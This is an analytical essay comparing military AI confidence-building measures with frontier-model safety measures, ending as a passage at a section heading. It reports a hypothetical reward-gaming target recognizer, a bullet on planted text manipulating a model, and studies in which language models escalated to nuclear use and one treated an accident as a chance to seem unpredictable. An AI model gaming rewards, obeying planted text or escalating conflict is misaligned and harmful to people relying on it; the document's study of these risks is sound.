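Both lists call for testing, but the testers are looking for different things. Military test and evaluation measures how well a system fulfils its intended purpose. *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) describes a hypothetical target-recognition system that would fail such a test without breaking down. The system earns a reward for every military truck it detects, so it learns to circle one small area and count the same truck repeatedly. Its designers can recognise this as a failure because they know what they wanted the system to do.

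Red teaming has no pass mark of the kind a weapon test can have, such as 99 trucks out of 100, because testers are looking for whatever else a model can do, including things its developer never considered. At best, they can report that they have found nothing dangerous so far.

The difference matters once a military adopts a general-purpose model. The Political Declaration calls for well-defined uses and testing within them. A navy could satisfy both by defining the use as "rating the threat from approaching ships" and testing only that. It would not learn whether the same model would draft a plan of attack if an officer asked for one. Puscas notes that large language models handle unfamiliar situations better than other AI systems, but adds that this ability creates other safety problems and requires more testing. A government told that a rival's system has passed its tests should therefore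 ask which kind of tests they were.

Marking and watermarking are also easy to confuse. Marking shows how autonomous a vehicle is and watermarking shows where content came from, but neither shows how much a person contributed to a decision. An order drafted by a model may carry a watermark even though a general read it carefully and decided to sign it. A boat will display the light for human control even if its remote pilot accepts every recommendation a model makes, in which case the model is in effect deciding.

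"Incident" also has two meanings. CNAS uses it mainly for an encounter between the forces of two states, and the proposed agreement would regulate how their vehicles behave. Shoker and colleagues cite that agreement in their discussion of incident sharing, where the aim is to learn from faults and near misses. Their other example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain's 2017 collision off Singapore, which killed ten sailors. New touchscreen controls and the crew's confusion about their settings contributed to the collision. An agreement on encounters would not have covered the accident, since no rival navy was involved, but a database of faults would have, and other navies that were fitting touchscreens could have learned from it.

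Puscas reports a similar problem in cyber diplomacy. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a regional security body, acknowledged in 2013 that they might misunderstand one another without agreed terms, and decided to exchange lists of national terminology and work towards a common glossary. Some participants in a UNIDIR workshop argued that definitions can wait, since states developed confidence-building measures for outer space without defining a space weapon. That argument is reasonable for "artificial intelligence", which states don't need to define before opening a hotline, but weaker for "test" or "incident", because a state that promises to share test results or report incidents has to know what it must disclose.

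### Measures without a partner

The two rows on limits share little beyond the heading. Off-limits areas have no counterpart on the frontier list because they depend on location. A patrol boat is either inside or outside a disputed strait, while a general-purpose model runs in a data centre and people can use it from almost anywhere. Launch rules restrict a government's own chain of command, and nothing developers do for the public resembles that.

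Refusal datasets have no counterpart on the military list. Developers do not know who will use a model, and some users will have bad intentions, so they train it to refuse some requests. A weapon has a small number of authorised users, and its owner wants it to work whenever they use it. The lock on a nuclear warhead comes closest, but it keeps out people without the code, whereas a model is supposed to refuse certain requests no matter who makes them.

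The two lists overlapped somewhat from the start. In 2021, the military list already included shared civilian research on AI safety, which sounds like a proposal from the frontier list. CNAS regarded this research as a modest step that need not involve armed forces, and thought a subject of common interest might attract more countries. It suggested choosing topics whose results would not help an adversary field better weapons, and Bucknall and colleagues later tried to choose such topics for general-purpose models.

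The frontier list also covers some military AI. Shoker and colleagues propose system cards for defence models and suggest that governments could incorporate the list's measures into existing commitments such as the Political Declaration. The Declaration describes AI broadly enough to include software that only makes recommendations and never controls a machine, so it covers a language model in a defence ministry. An endorsing government could therefore publish a system card for such a model as part of the information it has promised to release.

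The published model card would probably contain little detail. Puscas describes attacks in which an adversary records enough of a model's inputs and outputs to build a close copy. These attacks work best when the adversary already knows something about the model, and a detailed card could provide that knowledge. The Declaration also includes no commitments for the company that built the model, which may be the only party able to write a complete card.

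### UNIDIR's attempt at a single frame

Puscas has come closest to putting both kinds of AI into one scheme, in three studies for UNIDIR. The first, the framing paper of December 2022, covered only military uses because, Puscas explained, there was already more work on the safety of civilian AI and the project would fill the gap on the military side. The paper sorts technical risks into three classes: attacks on a system, weaknesses built into it, and problems in how people work with it. It then describes what failures could lead to, such as a system sending supplies to the wrong place, mistaking a civilian bus for a military vehicle, guiding a drone off course or firing on a threat that does not exist.

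Other dangers remain even if nothing malfunctions, and Puscas calls these risk multipliers. They include the rigid responses and rushed fielding that had worried Horowitz and Scharre. The paper calls AI as a whole a "general-purpose technology", as one might call electricity, but it does not discuss general-purpose models.

Puscas's 2023 study kept the three classes of technical risk and added three kinds of global security risk: miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. Language models used for intelligence work appear under miscalculation, because an error in a report can lead a government to misjudge a situation. Software that many people can adapt to new purposes appears under proliferation. This classification links a danger's technical origin to its political effect, whoever built the system. Shoker was one of the study's reviewers, so the two projects were connected.

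The 2024 report widened the scope from military uses to everything that affects international security, and divided the measures into actions to take and actions to avoid. The actions to take are meant for either transparency (information exchanges, notices, visits) or cooperation (contact points, consultations, training). Puscas calls the actions to avoid constraints. In multilateral talks, states have agreed on constraints less often than on the other kinds. All fourteen rows of the table above fit this scheme.

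They fit partly because the headings are so broad. A more useful part of the report is a set of questions that Puscas takes from the outer-space group: who should carry out a measure, what it is, why it is worth doing, and when and how it should happen. The same questions apply to proving that someone has carried it out. They work for both a naval rule on distances between ships and a developer's system card, but the answers involve different people and different evidence. Any neighbour with radar can confirm that a navy is following the rule, while only someone with access to the same version of the model can confirm what the system card says.

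The frame therefore puts the two lists under common headings without joining them. Puscas proposes ten measures for discussion, and none is specific to general-purpose models. Puscas suggests red teaming and incident reporting as subjects for scientists to discuss in Track II talks, but does not include system cards or watermarks. Several other measures, such as legal reviews and a code of conduct for autonomous weapons, are worded in terms of weapons.

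At a workshop in May 2024, diplomats from all the UN's regional groups scored these ideas from 1 to 4 for acceptability and impact. They found a public commitment to write a national AI strategy the most acceptable (3.7) but gave it only 3.3 for impact. Agreed limits on particular high-risk uses scored 3.2 for acceptability and 3.6 for impact. Regular talks between militaries about scenarios that might escalate did well on both, at 3.4 and 3.5. A new UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI came last, at 2.5 and 2.7. Puscas cautions that the scores illustrate the views of the states present and that a larger group might have answered differently. The scores still suggest that a merged list would struggle if it needed a new body to run it. The diplomats did not score system cards or other measures that companies would carry out, so the scores provide little evidence about the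 frontier list.

If governments leave that part out, companies may develop measures themselves, as they did in outer space. When talks on space stalled, commercial operators worked out best practices, which Puscas calls unofficial confidence-building measures, to protect their investments. AI companies have done something similar through the Frontier Model Forum. Most frontier measures depend on self-reporting, and the Biological Weapons Convention shows how that can go wrong. Many states submit the convention's yearly forms irregularly or not at all, and critics say the forms can fall behind the science. Some submissions contain mistakes only because national agencies failed to coordinate, but those mistakes can still damage trust.

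### A patrol boat fires

In one scenario from Puscas's 2023 study, a reconnaissance drone strays across a tense border because its vision system fails over a cluttered landscape. The neighbouring country may take this for a provocation and immediately respond with force. The military list covers this case fairly well because the fault lies in the drone's own navigation. In the following invented case, the fault lies in a model that somebody else built.

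Two countries, Northland and Southland, claim the same strait. Northland patrols it with autonomous boats. Its navy has bought a general-purpose model from a company and trained it further on naval reports. On each boat, the model processes radar tracks, radio traffic and intelligence summaries, and produces a threat assessment of every nearby vessel. Separate software steers the boat and fires its gun if the assessment is that an attack is imminent. One night a Southland coastguard cutter approaches. The model's assessment includes a radio message announcing an attack, although nobody sent one. The boat fires and kills two of the cutter's crew. Southland's leaders must quickly judge whether anyone in Northland intended the shot.

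Suppose first that both countries have adopted every measure on the military list except closing the strait to autonomous vessels, on which they could not agree. Southland has received notice of the patrols and recognises the light that marks an autonomous boat. Its radar shows that the boat kept the agreed distance. Northland had declared that its boats would never fire first, so Southland knows that this one broke the rule. Over the naval hotline, a Northland officer says that nobody ordered the shot. Southland also knows from Northland's published procedures that the navy is supposed to test weapons before deploying them.

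All of this helps, but it does not explain why the boat misidentified the cutter as an attacker. The officer on the line can probably describe the gun and the steering. He may not know why the model reported a message that did not exist, and no measure on the list requires him to mention that a model was on board. Even an internal inquiry could be difficult. The Political Declaration says a state's own defence staff should be able to audit a system's data and design, but here the company holds most of those records.

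Now suppose that the two countries have adopted only the frontier list. Southland can read the company's system card, which may warn that the model sometimes invents facts. Shoker and colleagues describe several ways in which such a model could mislead a military:

- It can introduce errors when it summarises surveillance data, and plausible falsehoods are hard to notice under pressure.
- It may work less well in some languages, perhaps including the one that Southland's crews speak.
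- An outsider can manipulate its output with planted text, which in this case could come from a third country that wants a clash.

The incident database might also contain a report from a shipping company whose copy of the model once invented a distress call. This information would give Southland good reason to take the possibility of an accident seriously, but not proof, because the card describes the company's model and the navy had trained its copy further. A provenance record could name the exact version that wrote the assessment, but the assessment is in Northland's classified files, so Southland cannot examine it. The frontier list also does not cover how close the boat may come to another vessel, what must happen before it fires, or whether a person could have stopped it. The company may not know these things either, since it does not see what the navy does with the model.

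The military measures describe the vehicle and the frontier measures describe the model, but no measure on either list covers the connection between them. Even with both lists in force, Southland would not learn how the model's assessment led to the shot. The software may have fired on that assessment alone, or it may have needed confirmation from a second sensor. An officer ashore may have had thirty seconds to object, or no chance at all. Southland would also want to know whether Northland's other boats are running the same model that night.

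UNIDIR's classification covers the whole chain. Under it, the invented message would count as a safety failure, the navy's reliance on the model as a problem of human–machine interaction, and the shot as a risk of escalation. But none of the ten proposed measures makes anyone responsible for telling Southland about the model. Puscas records a closer suggestion from the 2024 workshop, where participants mentioned a possible mechanism for signalling that a system has behaved unexpectedly.

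Such a signal would help most if it included something Southland could see for itself. For example, Northland might announce that it was recalling every boat that carried the same version of the model. Southland could not confirm the version, but it would soon see on radar whether the boats were returning to port.

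## Why the two lists developed separately

Neither list would have told Southland about the model inside the patrol boat. It is not obvious why the lists stayed separate, since some of the same people worked on both, and governments announced steps on both kinds of AI within a day of each other in November 2023. Five differences might explain it: when the lists were written, what harm the writers feared, who owns the systems, what outsiders can observe, and what each forum may discuss.

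### Timing

CNAS held the workshops behind its 2021 list in 2019 and 2020, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Horowitz and Scharre already knew of general-purpose language models. They cited a dismissive article about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to support their claim that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance. Their examples of impressive AI were single-purpose programs that played StarCraft, Dota 2, poker or go, or flew dogfights. Authors with such systems in mind would tend to think of AI as a component of a particular weapon or warning system, and would have little reason to ask what else it could do.

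Toner took a similar view of the technology at the March 2021 panel. According to CNAS's transcript, she said machine learning was fantastic at recommending the next Netflix show but terrible in any setting where the outcome really matters, which she thought included nearly everything on a battlefield.

Timing therefore explains why the military list omits red teaming of chat models, but not why it omits system cards. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, an earlier form of the same idea, in January 2019, in a paper that Shoker and colleagues cite. A defence ministry could have published such a card for a target-recognition system in 2021, but the CNAS list did not include this measure.

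Timing explains even less of what happened after 2023. The later CNAS project on uncrewed vehicles looked five to fifteen years ahead, and its workshop took place several months after GPT-4 came out. Founders Pledge reports that AI safety came up in the discussion, including the point that participants should consider the near-term implications of increasingly powerful frontier models. The project's 2024 report was still about vehicles.

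### Different disasters

The people who drew up the lists also had different disasters in mind. The typical disaster on the military list is a clash between two armed forces that neither government wanted, while on the frontier list it is someone using a model to help build a weapon or forge a president's voice. Notices and rules for encounters suit a clash because one government can use them to reassure another that is afraid. They do nothing about a terrorist group that asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent, since the group will not announce its plans, so the model has to refuse. This difference in feared harms explains well why some measures, such as refusal datasets and off-limits areas, appear on only one list.

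It also shaped the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the meeting, set two priorities: misuse, for example by someone planning a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The organisers particularly wanted to combat misuse by non-state actors. An accidental clash between two navies fits neither priority well, unless it happens because they lose control of a frontier model.

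The contrast between the lists is less sharp in the texts themselves. When Scharre asked the 2021 panel about the risks of military competition in AI, Toner named proliferation first. She worried that large countries would develop technologies, such as autonomous drones, that mostly helped smaller actors. Horowitz and Scharre thought AI's links to biosecurity and to cybersecurity deserved more research, and both subjects later became central to the frontier list.

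Shoker and colleagues, in turn, drew on military work for the frontier list. They open with accidents, inadvertent escalation and unintentional conflict, and they take their definitions of all three from a 2021 article by Horowitz and Kahn on military AI. They also raise a classic problem of nuclear strategy. Machine learning might improve sensors so much that submarines could no longer hide at sea, and a country that relied on hidden submarines to strike back would then feel less secure. The two groups of authors gave different weight to largely the same fears, which is a weak reason for separate lists.

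### Private developers and armed forces

Ownership looks like a simpler explanation, since armed forces hold the systems on the military list while companies build general-purpose models. Shoker and colleagues conclude that engineers will have to build many of the frontier measures into the technology, in collaboration with private companies. They also point out that developers were already working on some of the measures as consumer protections, so much of the remaining work was to persuade people that the same steps would help international security.

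A diplomat would not have come across most of these practices, and an engineer might not see why diplomats should be involved. Puscas reports that in cybersecurity, many of the technicians who handle incidents see multilateral confidence-building measures as new names for standards they have followed for years.

Private ownership alone doesn't explain why the frontier list needs developers, since private companies also build missiles and warships, and nobody concludes that a naval agreement must include the shipyard. A better explanation is who controls use. Missile manufacturers sell to governments, which usually decide who else may buy the missiles and are accountable for firing them. A model developer sells access to the same model to a bank, a student and perhaps an army, and no single government is accountable for all of them. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the record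 better than ownership alone. It stops applying once an armed force has its own copy of a model, because a government is then accountable for that copy, just as it is for a missile.

The boundary was never very firm. Steene and Jenks count even a ministry's office software as military AI, and the ministry may buy it from the same firms that supply ordinary businesses. In 2021 Toner noted that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted the Pentagon to bring in more private-sector products. She thought this was sensible for office work but wanted far more caution with anything that might kill people.

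### What outsiders can see

Two of the most developed ideas on the military list, the autonomous incidents agreement and off-limits areas, depend on a foreign navy being able to watch how a vessel behaves. Neither would work for a program running in a data centre, because a model's abilities appear only when someone tests it.

The difficulty of checking a model is not enough to explain why advocates of the military list left models out, because they accepted other promises that nobody could check. Horowitz and Scharre included measures on test procedures and on human control of nuclear launches, although no outsider can watch a ministry follow its procedures or see whether a person would make the decision to launch. At the 2021 panel, Horowitz thought a declaration could create a norm without verification. Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR agreed that research on verification was important, but said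 that governments could not wait years for it before reducing any risk.

Better tools may also narrow the difference. At the same panel, Toner described research on how one computer can check a property of another system without revealing that system to inspectors. She compared this to an airport sniffer dog, which lets border officers find out whether a suitcase contains something forbidden without opening it. An inspector might use the method to confirm that a warning system runs an approved version of its software, or that a model has passed an agreed test. Toner and Horowitz both said the work is at an early stage. The method would apply equally to a general-purpose model and to a weapon's software, so observability is not a lasting reason for two lists.

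### What each forum may discuss

The expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons deals with lethal autonomous weapons. In 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, which Puscas considers important but restrictive because they cover only that class of weapons. Confidence-building measures have been on the group's timetable since March 2023, but a state that wanted to discuss a language model that writes intelligence summaries would have to argue that the model was part of a weapon.

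The dispute over a treaty also affects what the group does with these measures. According to Puscas, governments that want a binding treaty, including Pakistan and members of the Non-Aligned Movement, insist that confidence-building measures must not replace one. Others regard the measures as a goal in themselves. Türkiye wants to give them priority as a first step, while Britain has argued that a treaty could not replace them. Delegates could easily see a proposal to add general-purpose models as an attempt to change the subject. That is a guess, but it would help explain why the group has not tried to add them.

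Civilian instruments mostly exclude military AI in so many words:

- EU AI Act (2024): Article 2 exempts systems that people supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's preamble adds that a system supplied for both military and civilian purposes remains covered.
- Council of Europe convention on AI (2024): Article 3 leaves out national defence. It also allows a state not to apply the convention where it is protecting its national security interests.
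- UN scientific panel on AI (2025): the General Assembly resolution that created the panel confines its work to the non-military domain.

The Council of Europe excluded national defence because its founding statute of 1949 had already placed defence outside its competence, not because of how AI works. The EU's exclusion likewise reflects the powers that member states keep over national security. The AI Act's preamble also says that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

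Bletchley is the exception. The British introduction to the summit defines AI safety as preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, including harms to nations. A military accident would fit this definition. The document never says that the summit will exclude military AI, and it does not mention the subject when it sets out the summit's focus. It does address wider harms such as misinformation and bias, explaining that other international processes already deal with them and that the summit should not duplicate that work.

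The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) reports that on the second day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met leading AI companies and recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for critical risks, including risks to national security. China was not among the countries listed. "National security" presumably meant dangers that a model might create for a country, such as help with a weapon, rather than how the country's own forces might use the model.

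On the first day of the summit, 1 November, Vice-President Harris announced in London that other governments had endorsed the Political Declaration. The United States and Singapore joined both the Declaration and the testing statement within a few weeks. Governments therefore knew about military AI when they kept it out of the summit's focus, and they were promoting a separate text on it at the same time.

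Both sets of documents also include language meant to avoid interfering with other forums, which helps to keep the subjects apart. The British organisers wanted the summit to complement existing work. The states that endorse the Declaration undertake to promote it in other forums "without prejudice to ongoing discussions on related subjects", which protects the weapons talks. This restraint is sensible, but if every new forum avoids the subjects that others cover, a system that falls between those subjects may never be discussed.

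The table applies these scopes to a general-purpose language model that a defence ministry has adapted and uses only to summarise intelligence.

| Forum or text | Scope | Is this model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| UN weapons convention, expert group | Lethal autonomous weapons | Not as a summarising tool |
| Political Declaration | All military AI of the endorsing states | Yes, but only through the state and without legal force |
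| Bletchley summit | Frontier AI, especially misuse and loss of control | Not excluded, but military use is not mentioned |
| EU AI Act | AI systems and models in the EU, with exemptions | The ministry's exclusive use is exempt |
| Council of Europe convention | AI that may affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law | No, if the use concerns national defence |
| UN scientific panel | AI in the non-military domain | No |

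Of the five explanations, mandates best explain why the separation has lasted among governments. They explain much less about the think tanks, which had no mandate to respect. Puscas's project was also free to look beyond military uses, but its ten proposals included nothing specific to general-purpose models, so it produced no such measure for a mandate to exclude.

### The people who worked on both

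The groups that produced the two lists knew each other, so the separation needs another explanation. Michael Depp and Bill Drexel of CNAS and Alexa Wehsener of the Institute for Security and Technology were among the 2023 workshop paper's authors. Depp later wrote the comparison of the Political Declaration's two versions. Lauren Kahn, who had written with Horowitz on military measures since 2020, commented on a draft of the workshop paper. The paper also refers to both the autonomous incidents agreement and the Political Declaration.

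Wehsener, Andrew Reddie and Leah Walker wrote the 2023 list of measures for nuclear command and control with Philip Reiner. All three also co-wrote the workshop paper, and Reiner gave feedback on it. They thus helped to write two quite different lists within a year, and the main thing that had changed was the assignment. The State Department's arms control bureau had paid for work on nuclear systems, while OpenAI was hosting a workshop on the kind of model it sells. This suggests that a list depends heavily on who asks for it and who is expected to carry it out. One overlapping group is a small sample, and other authors contributed to the workshop paper, but the overlap is hard to reconcile with the idea of two closed communities.

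Contact had begun earlier. Toner and Luke Muehlhauser, who both worked on AI policy, reviewed the 2021 CNAS paper, along with Lora Saalman, a specialist on China and nuclear issues. Two years later, the workshop paper quoted Toner on the meaning of "foundation model". Some of the CNAS workshops took place at Stanford and Oxford, which both had many AI researchers.

The funding overlapped too. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funded the CNAS paper of 2021. Founders Pledge funded the later study of the incidents agreement. As part of its work on military AI, it also supported the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which co-hosted the main frontier AI workshop with OpenAI. Microsoft is among the funders of UNIDIR's work on AI, alongside nine governments.

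The two groups knew one another but did not necessarily think alike. Scharre told the 2021 panel that he consistently saw a "disconnect" between people in technical machine learning and people in defence. From the Pentagon he heard more about hacking than about whether the systems were safe. He thought the Pentagon's engineers probably understood the problem, but the message from senior leaders was to go faster and sort out testing later. Horowitz disagreed in part. He thought the Pentagon understood the limits of machine learning better than outsiders supposed, and that the best evidence was that it had not deployed the wilder systems people worried about.

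Toner said that several people she spoke to, some from campaign groups and some from Europe, took the report of the National Security Commission as a strong endorsement of autonomous weapons. Scharre found nothing new in the report's position on those weapons, and Toner agreed. If readers could disagree this much about a public report, a short notice from a rival's defence ministry could be misunderstood even more. The disconnect probably slowed the exchange of ideas, but it cannot have been decisive, because people such as Reddie and Wehsener understood both subjects and still wrote separate lists.

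### Arguments for keeping the lists apart

Some of the reasons for keeping the lists separate are good, and secrecy is perhaps the most serious. Shoker and colleagues observe that states often avoid security agreements that require too much openness about their capabilities. It follows, though they do not say so, that adding military subjects to civilian exchanges could bring military secrecy with them. Suppose that American, British and Chinese researchers meet to compare tests for whether a public model invents facts. If the agenda also includes models that armed forces use, the defence ministries will want to approve the participants and review the slides. Some researchers will then be unable to attend, and those who do attend will share less.

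The history of confidence-building measures for space supports the concern. Puscas attributes the long delays in agreeing on them to the difficulty of balancing openness against what states see as their national security interests.

A narrow agreement is also easier to reach. Shoker and colleagues point out that bargaining takes less time and money when fewer parties are involved. Puscas suggests states could begin with a single-purpose measure on AI safety, such as a way to report incidents, and add others over time.

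Vignard's account of the autonomous weapons talks shows how easily a large forum can stall. In 2019 states agreed to hold 25 days of discussion over the following two years. When the pandemic came, the group managed one week of partly online meetings by March 2021, and some governments refused to take part because the meetings were not fully in person. The pandemic was an unusual cause, but the talks still require consensus, and a forum for both lists would give more governments more reasons to object.

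Founders Pledge also thought that military AI might be easier to make progress on than AI safety in general, because American officials already care about national security. On this view, advocates of an incidents agreement should not tie it to wider and more contested questions about frontier models. The argument was plausible in 2023 but has weakened since, because the most capable models are now a national security subject themselves, as the reaction to Mythos showed.

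### Arguments against

The main argument against separation is that some systems fall between the two lists. Shoker and colleagues noticed this gap in the weapons talks in 2023. The model in the table shows how far the problem extends, because only the Political Declaration clearly covers that model, and China and Russia have not endorsed the Declaration. The developer's safety commitments may not help much either, because the ministry has changed the model and may run it where the developer cannot see it.

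Founders Pledge drew a broader lesson from the CNAS workshop it had funded, describing the various risks of AI as "linked, not separate". This is in slight tension with its tactical argument, but the two are compatible, because risks can be linked even if governments find it easier to negotiate about them one at a time.

Keeping the lists separate also causes a practical problem, which neither Founders Pledge nor Shoker and colleagues spell out. A copy of a model usually inherits faults from the original. If users of the public version discover that it invents radio messages, a navy that has built the same model into its patrol boats needs to know quickly. An incident database for companies might hold that report for months before anyone in the navy saw it. The database would probably not list which armed forces use the model, so a neighbouring country could not tell whether to worry.

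The two sets of arguments mostly concern different things. Secrecy and slow negotiations are reasons not to put soldiers, diplomats and company researchers in one forum, while the gap in coverage is a reason to get information about a fault to whoever is using the system. A developer could warn every customer, including a defence ministry, about a serious fault in a model without learning how the ministry uses it. The civilian exchange would stay as open as before, but the neighbouring country would still learn nothing, because only the ministry could say that it had the model and what it had done about the fault.

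## General-purpose models in military use, 2023–2026

Outsiders know roughly which models the American armed forces have. In July 2025 the Pentagon picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it build AI workflows for important national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). On 31 August 2026 it announced that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were joining Google's Gemini on its department-wide portal for generative AI (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

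The likely uses were clear by March 2024, when *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, *Lawfare*, 2024) listed tasks that a large language model could take over from purpose-built software. It could summarise intelligence, pick out targets, advise on decisions, label satellite images, automate cyber operations and become part of nuclear command and control.

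Two years later, news reports linked Anthropic's model, Claude, to actual operations. Claude was used in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera account relayed in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. In March, the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Neither account makes clear what Claude did, which could be anything from editing reports to proposing targets.

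Little of this became public through anything like a confidence-building measure. The Intercept had to sue for the contract records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), and much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's terms came out of a dispute that went to court.

### What the developers allow

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published principles for its national security work. Its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

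Anthropic had insisted on similar limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, whose contract with the company was worth up to $200 million, wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes" and would not let a supplier decide how it used a tool it had bought. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, that label had historically been reserved for foreign adversaries.

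In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and struck them down on 27 August as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling allows the Pentagon to continue removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to Adevărul.

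The two courts took different views of what a developer can do to a model after a military has installed it. The Washington majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the contract allowed. Lin found that Anthropic had no back door into models deployed in national security systems, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported. If she is right, the developer also cannot observe how its model behaves there, so only the ministry can describe the model in use, though the developer can still describe the model it delivered.

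Neither list includes contract terms like these, and they would reassure a foreign government only a little. In the invented case of Northland's patrol boat, the general-purpose model only rated the threat and separate software fired the gun, so a lawyer could argue that the model never "directed" a weapon. If an intelligence summary persuades a general to attack, the decision is not automated either, because the general makes it. The terms also bind only one company's customer, which can switch to another company.

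Military copies of a model may also refuse fewer requests than the public product, and refusals are the behaviour that outsiders can test most easily. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". One ordinary reason to want this is that a model trained to avoid talk of weapons is of little use to an artillery officer. But a foreign analyst who sees public ChatGPT refuse a question cannot assume that the Pentagon's copy would refuse it too.

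### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied what such models recommend when war is close. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run fictional nations in a wargame. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases the games ended in nuclear use.

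Those models are now several generations old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer ones and a more elaborate game. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, running from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw them only as verbal descriptions. Payne scored the options on a scale up to 1,000 and recorded how often each model crossed four nuclear thresholds:

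| Model | Nuclear alert or show of force | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% of games | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is based on three instances. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation randomly replaced its already severe choice with a more extreme one.

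Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model used them. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne admits that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Still, a ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have underestimated its use of nuclear weapons.

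The random accidents are the part of the games most relevant to confidence-building. At least one occurred in 86% of the games, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2's rationale treated the event as a useful chance to seem unpredictable. Hotlines are meant to make each side more predictable to the other, so a staff that asked a model to draft its hotline message after an accident might get advice that defeats that purpose.

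*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large study. It comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, and it uses single questions instead of a game. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, which the team turned into 9,514 prompts by varying the country seeking advice and adding or removing sentences about the danger. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, for 380,560 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

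The models chose a nuclear option, either threat or use, in 8% to 23% of their answers. ERNIE had the lowest share and GLM the highest, and both are Chinese. Nearly all the nuclear choices were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers.

That figure and Payne's table count different things, so they can differ this much even though GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Payne's table counts a game of about 16 turns if a model crosses the threshold at least once, while the benchmark counts every answer separately. Payne's models could also lose, and they faced an opponent that remembered what they had done. The benchmark is probably closer to how an officer would consult a model early in a crisis, while the game may better show the risks of long exchanges under pressure.

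For a command staff, the benchmark's more worrying result is that models often answered the same prompt inconsistently. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42%. An officer who asks once has no sign that the next answer could be quite different. But consistency doesn't make a model safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

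The answers also depended on which country was asking. Across all models, the nuclear options made up 31% of answers when North Korea sought advice and 10% when the United States did. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser would take account of them. They also cite Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. The benchmark's prompts were all in English.

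Neither study shows what a real command staff would do with such advice. Payne assigned each side a leader with a fixed temperament, so part of what looks like a model's character was assigned to it. The benchmark offered only fixed options, so models could not ask for more information or call an ally. When the team reran a sample with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers, though most of their proposed alternatives resembled an option already on the list. No officers answered the same questions for comparison, so it is unknown whether 8% or 23% is high by human standards. A model in service would also work with its own instructions, documents and software tools, which could change its answers in either direction.

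The largest gap is the people. A staff includes lawyers, intelligence officers and a commander who may ignore the model or follow it without much thought. Older experiments give some reason to fear uncritical reliance, which could make even a model that isn't especially aggressive dangerous. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites research in which people monitoring a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid had failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when their training and other sound evidence contradicted it.

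### A nuclear rule that covers advice

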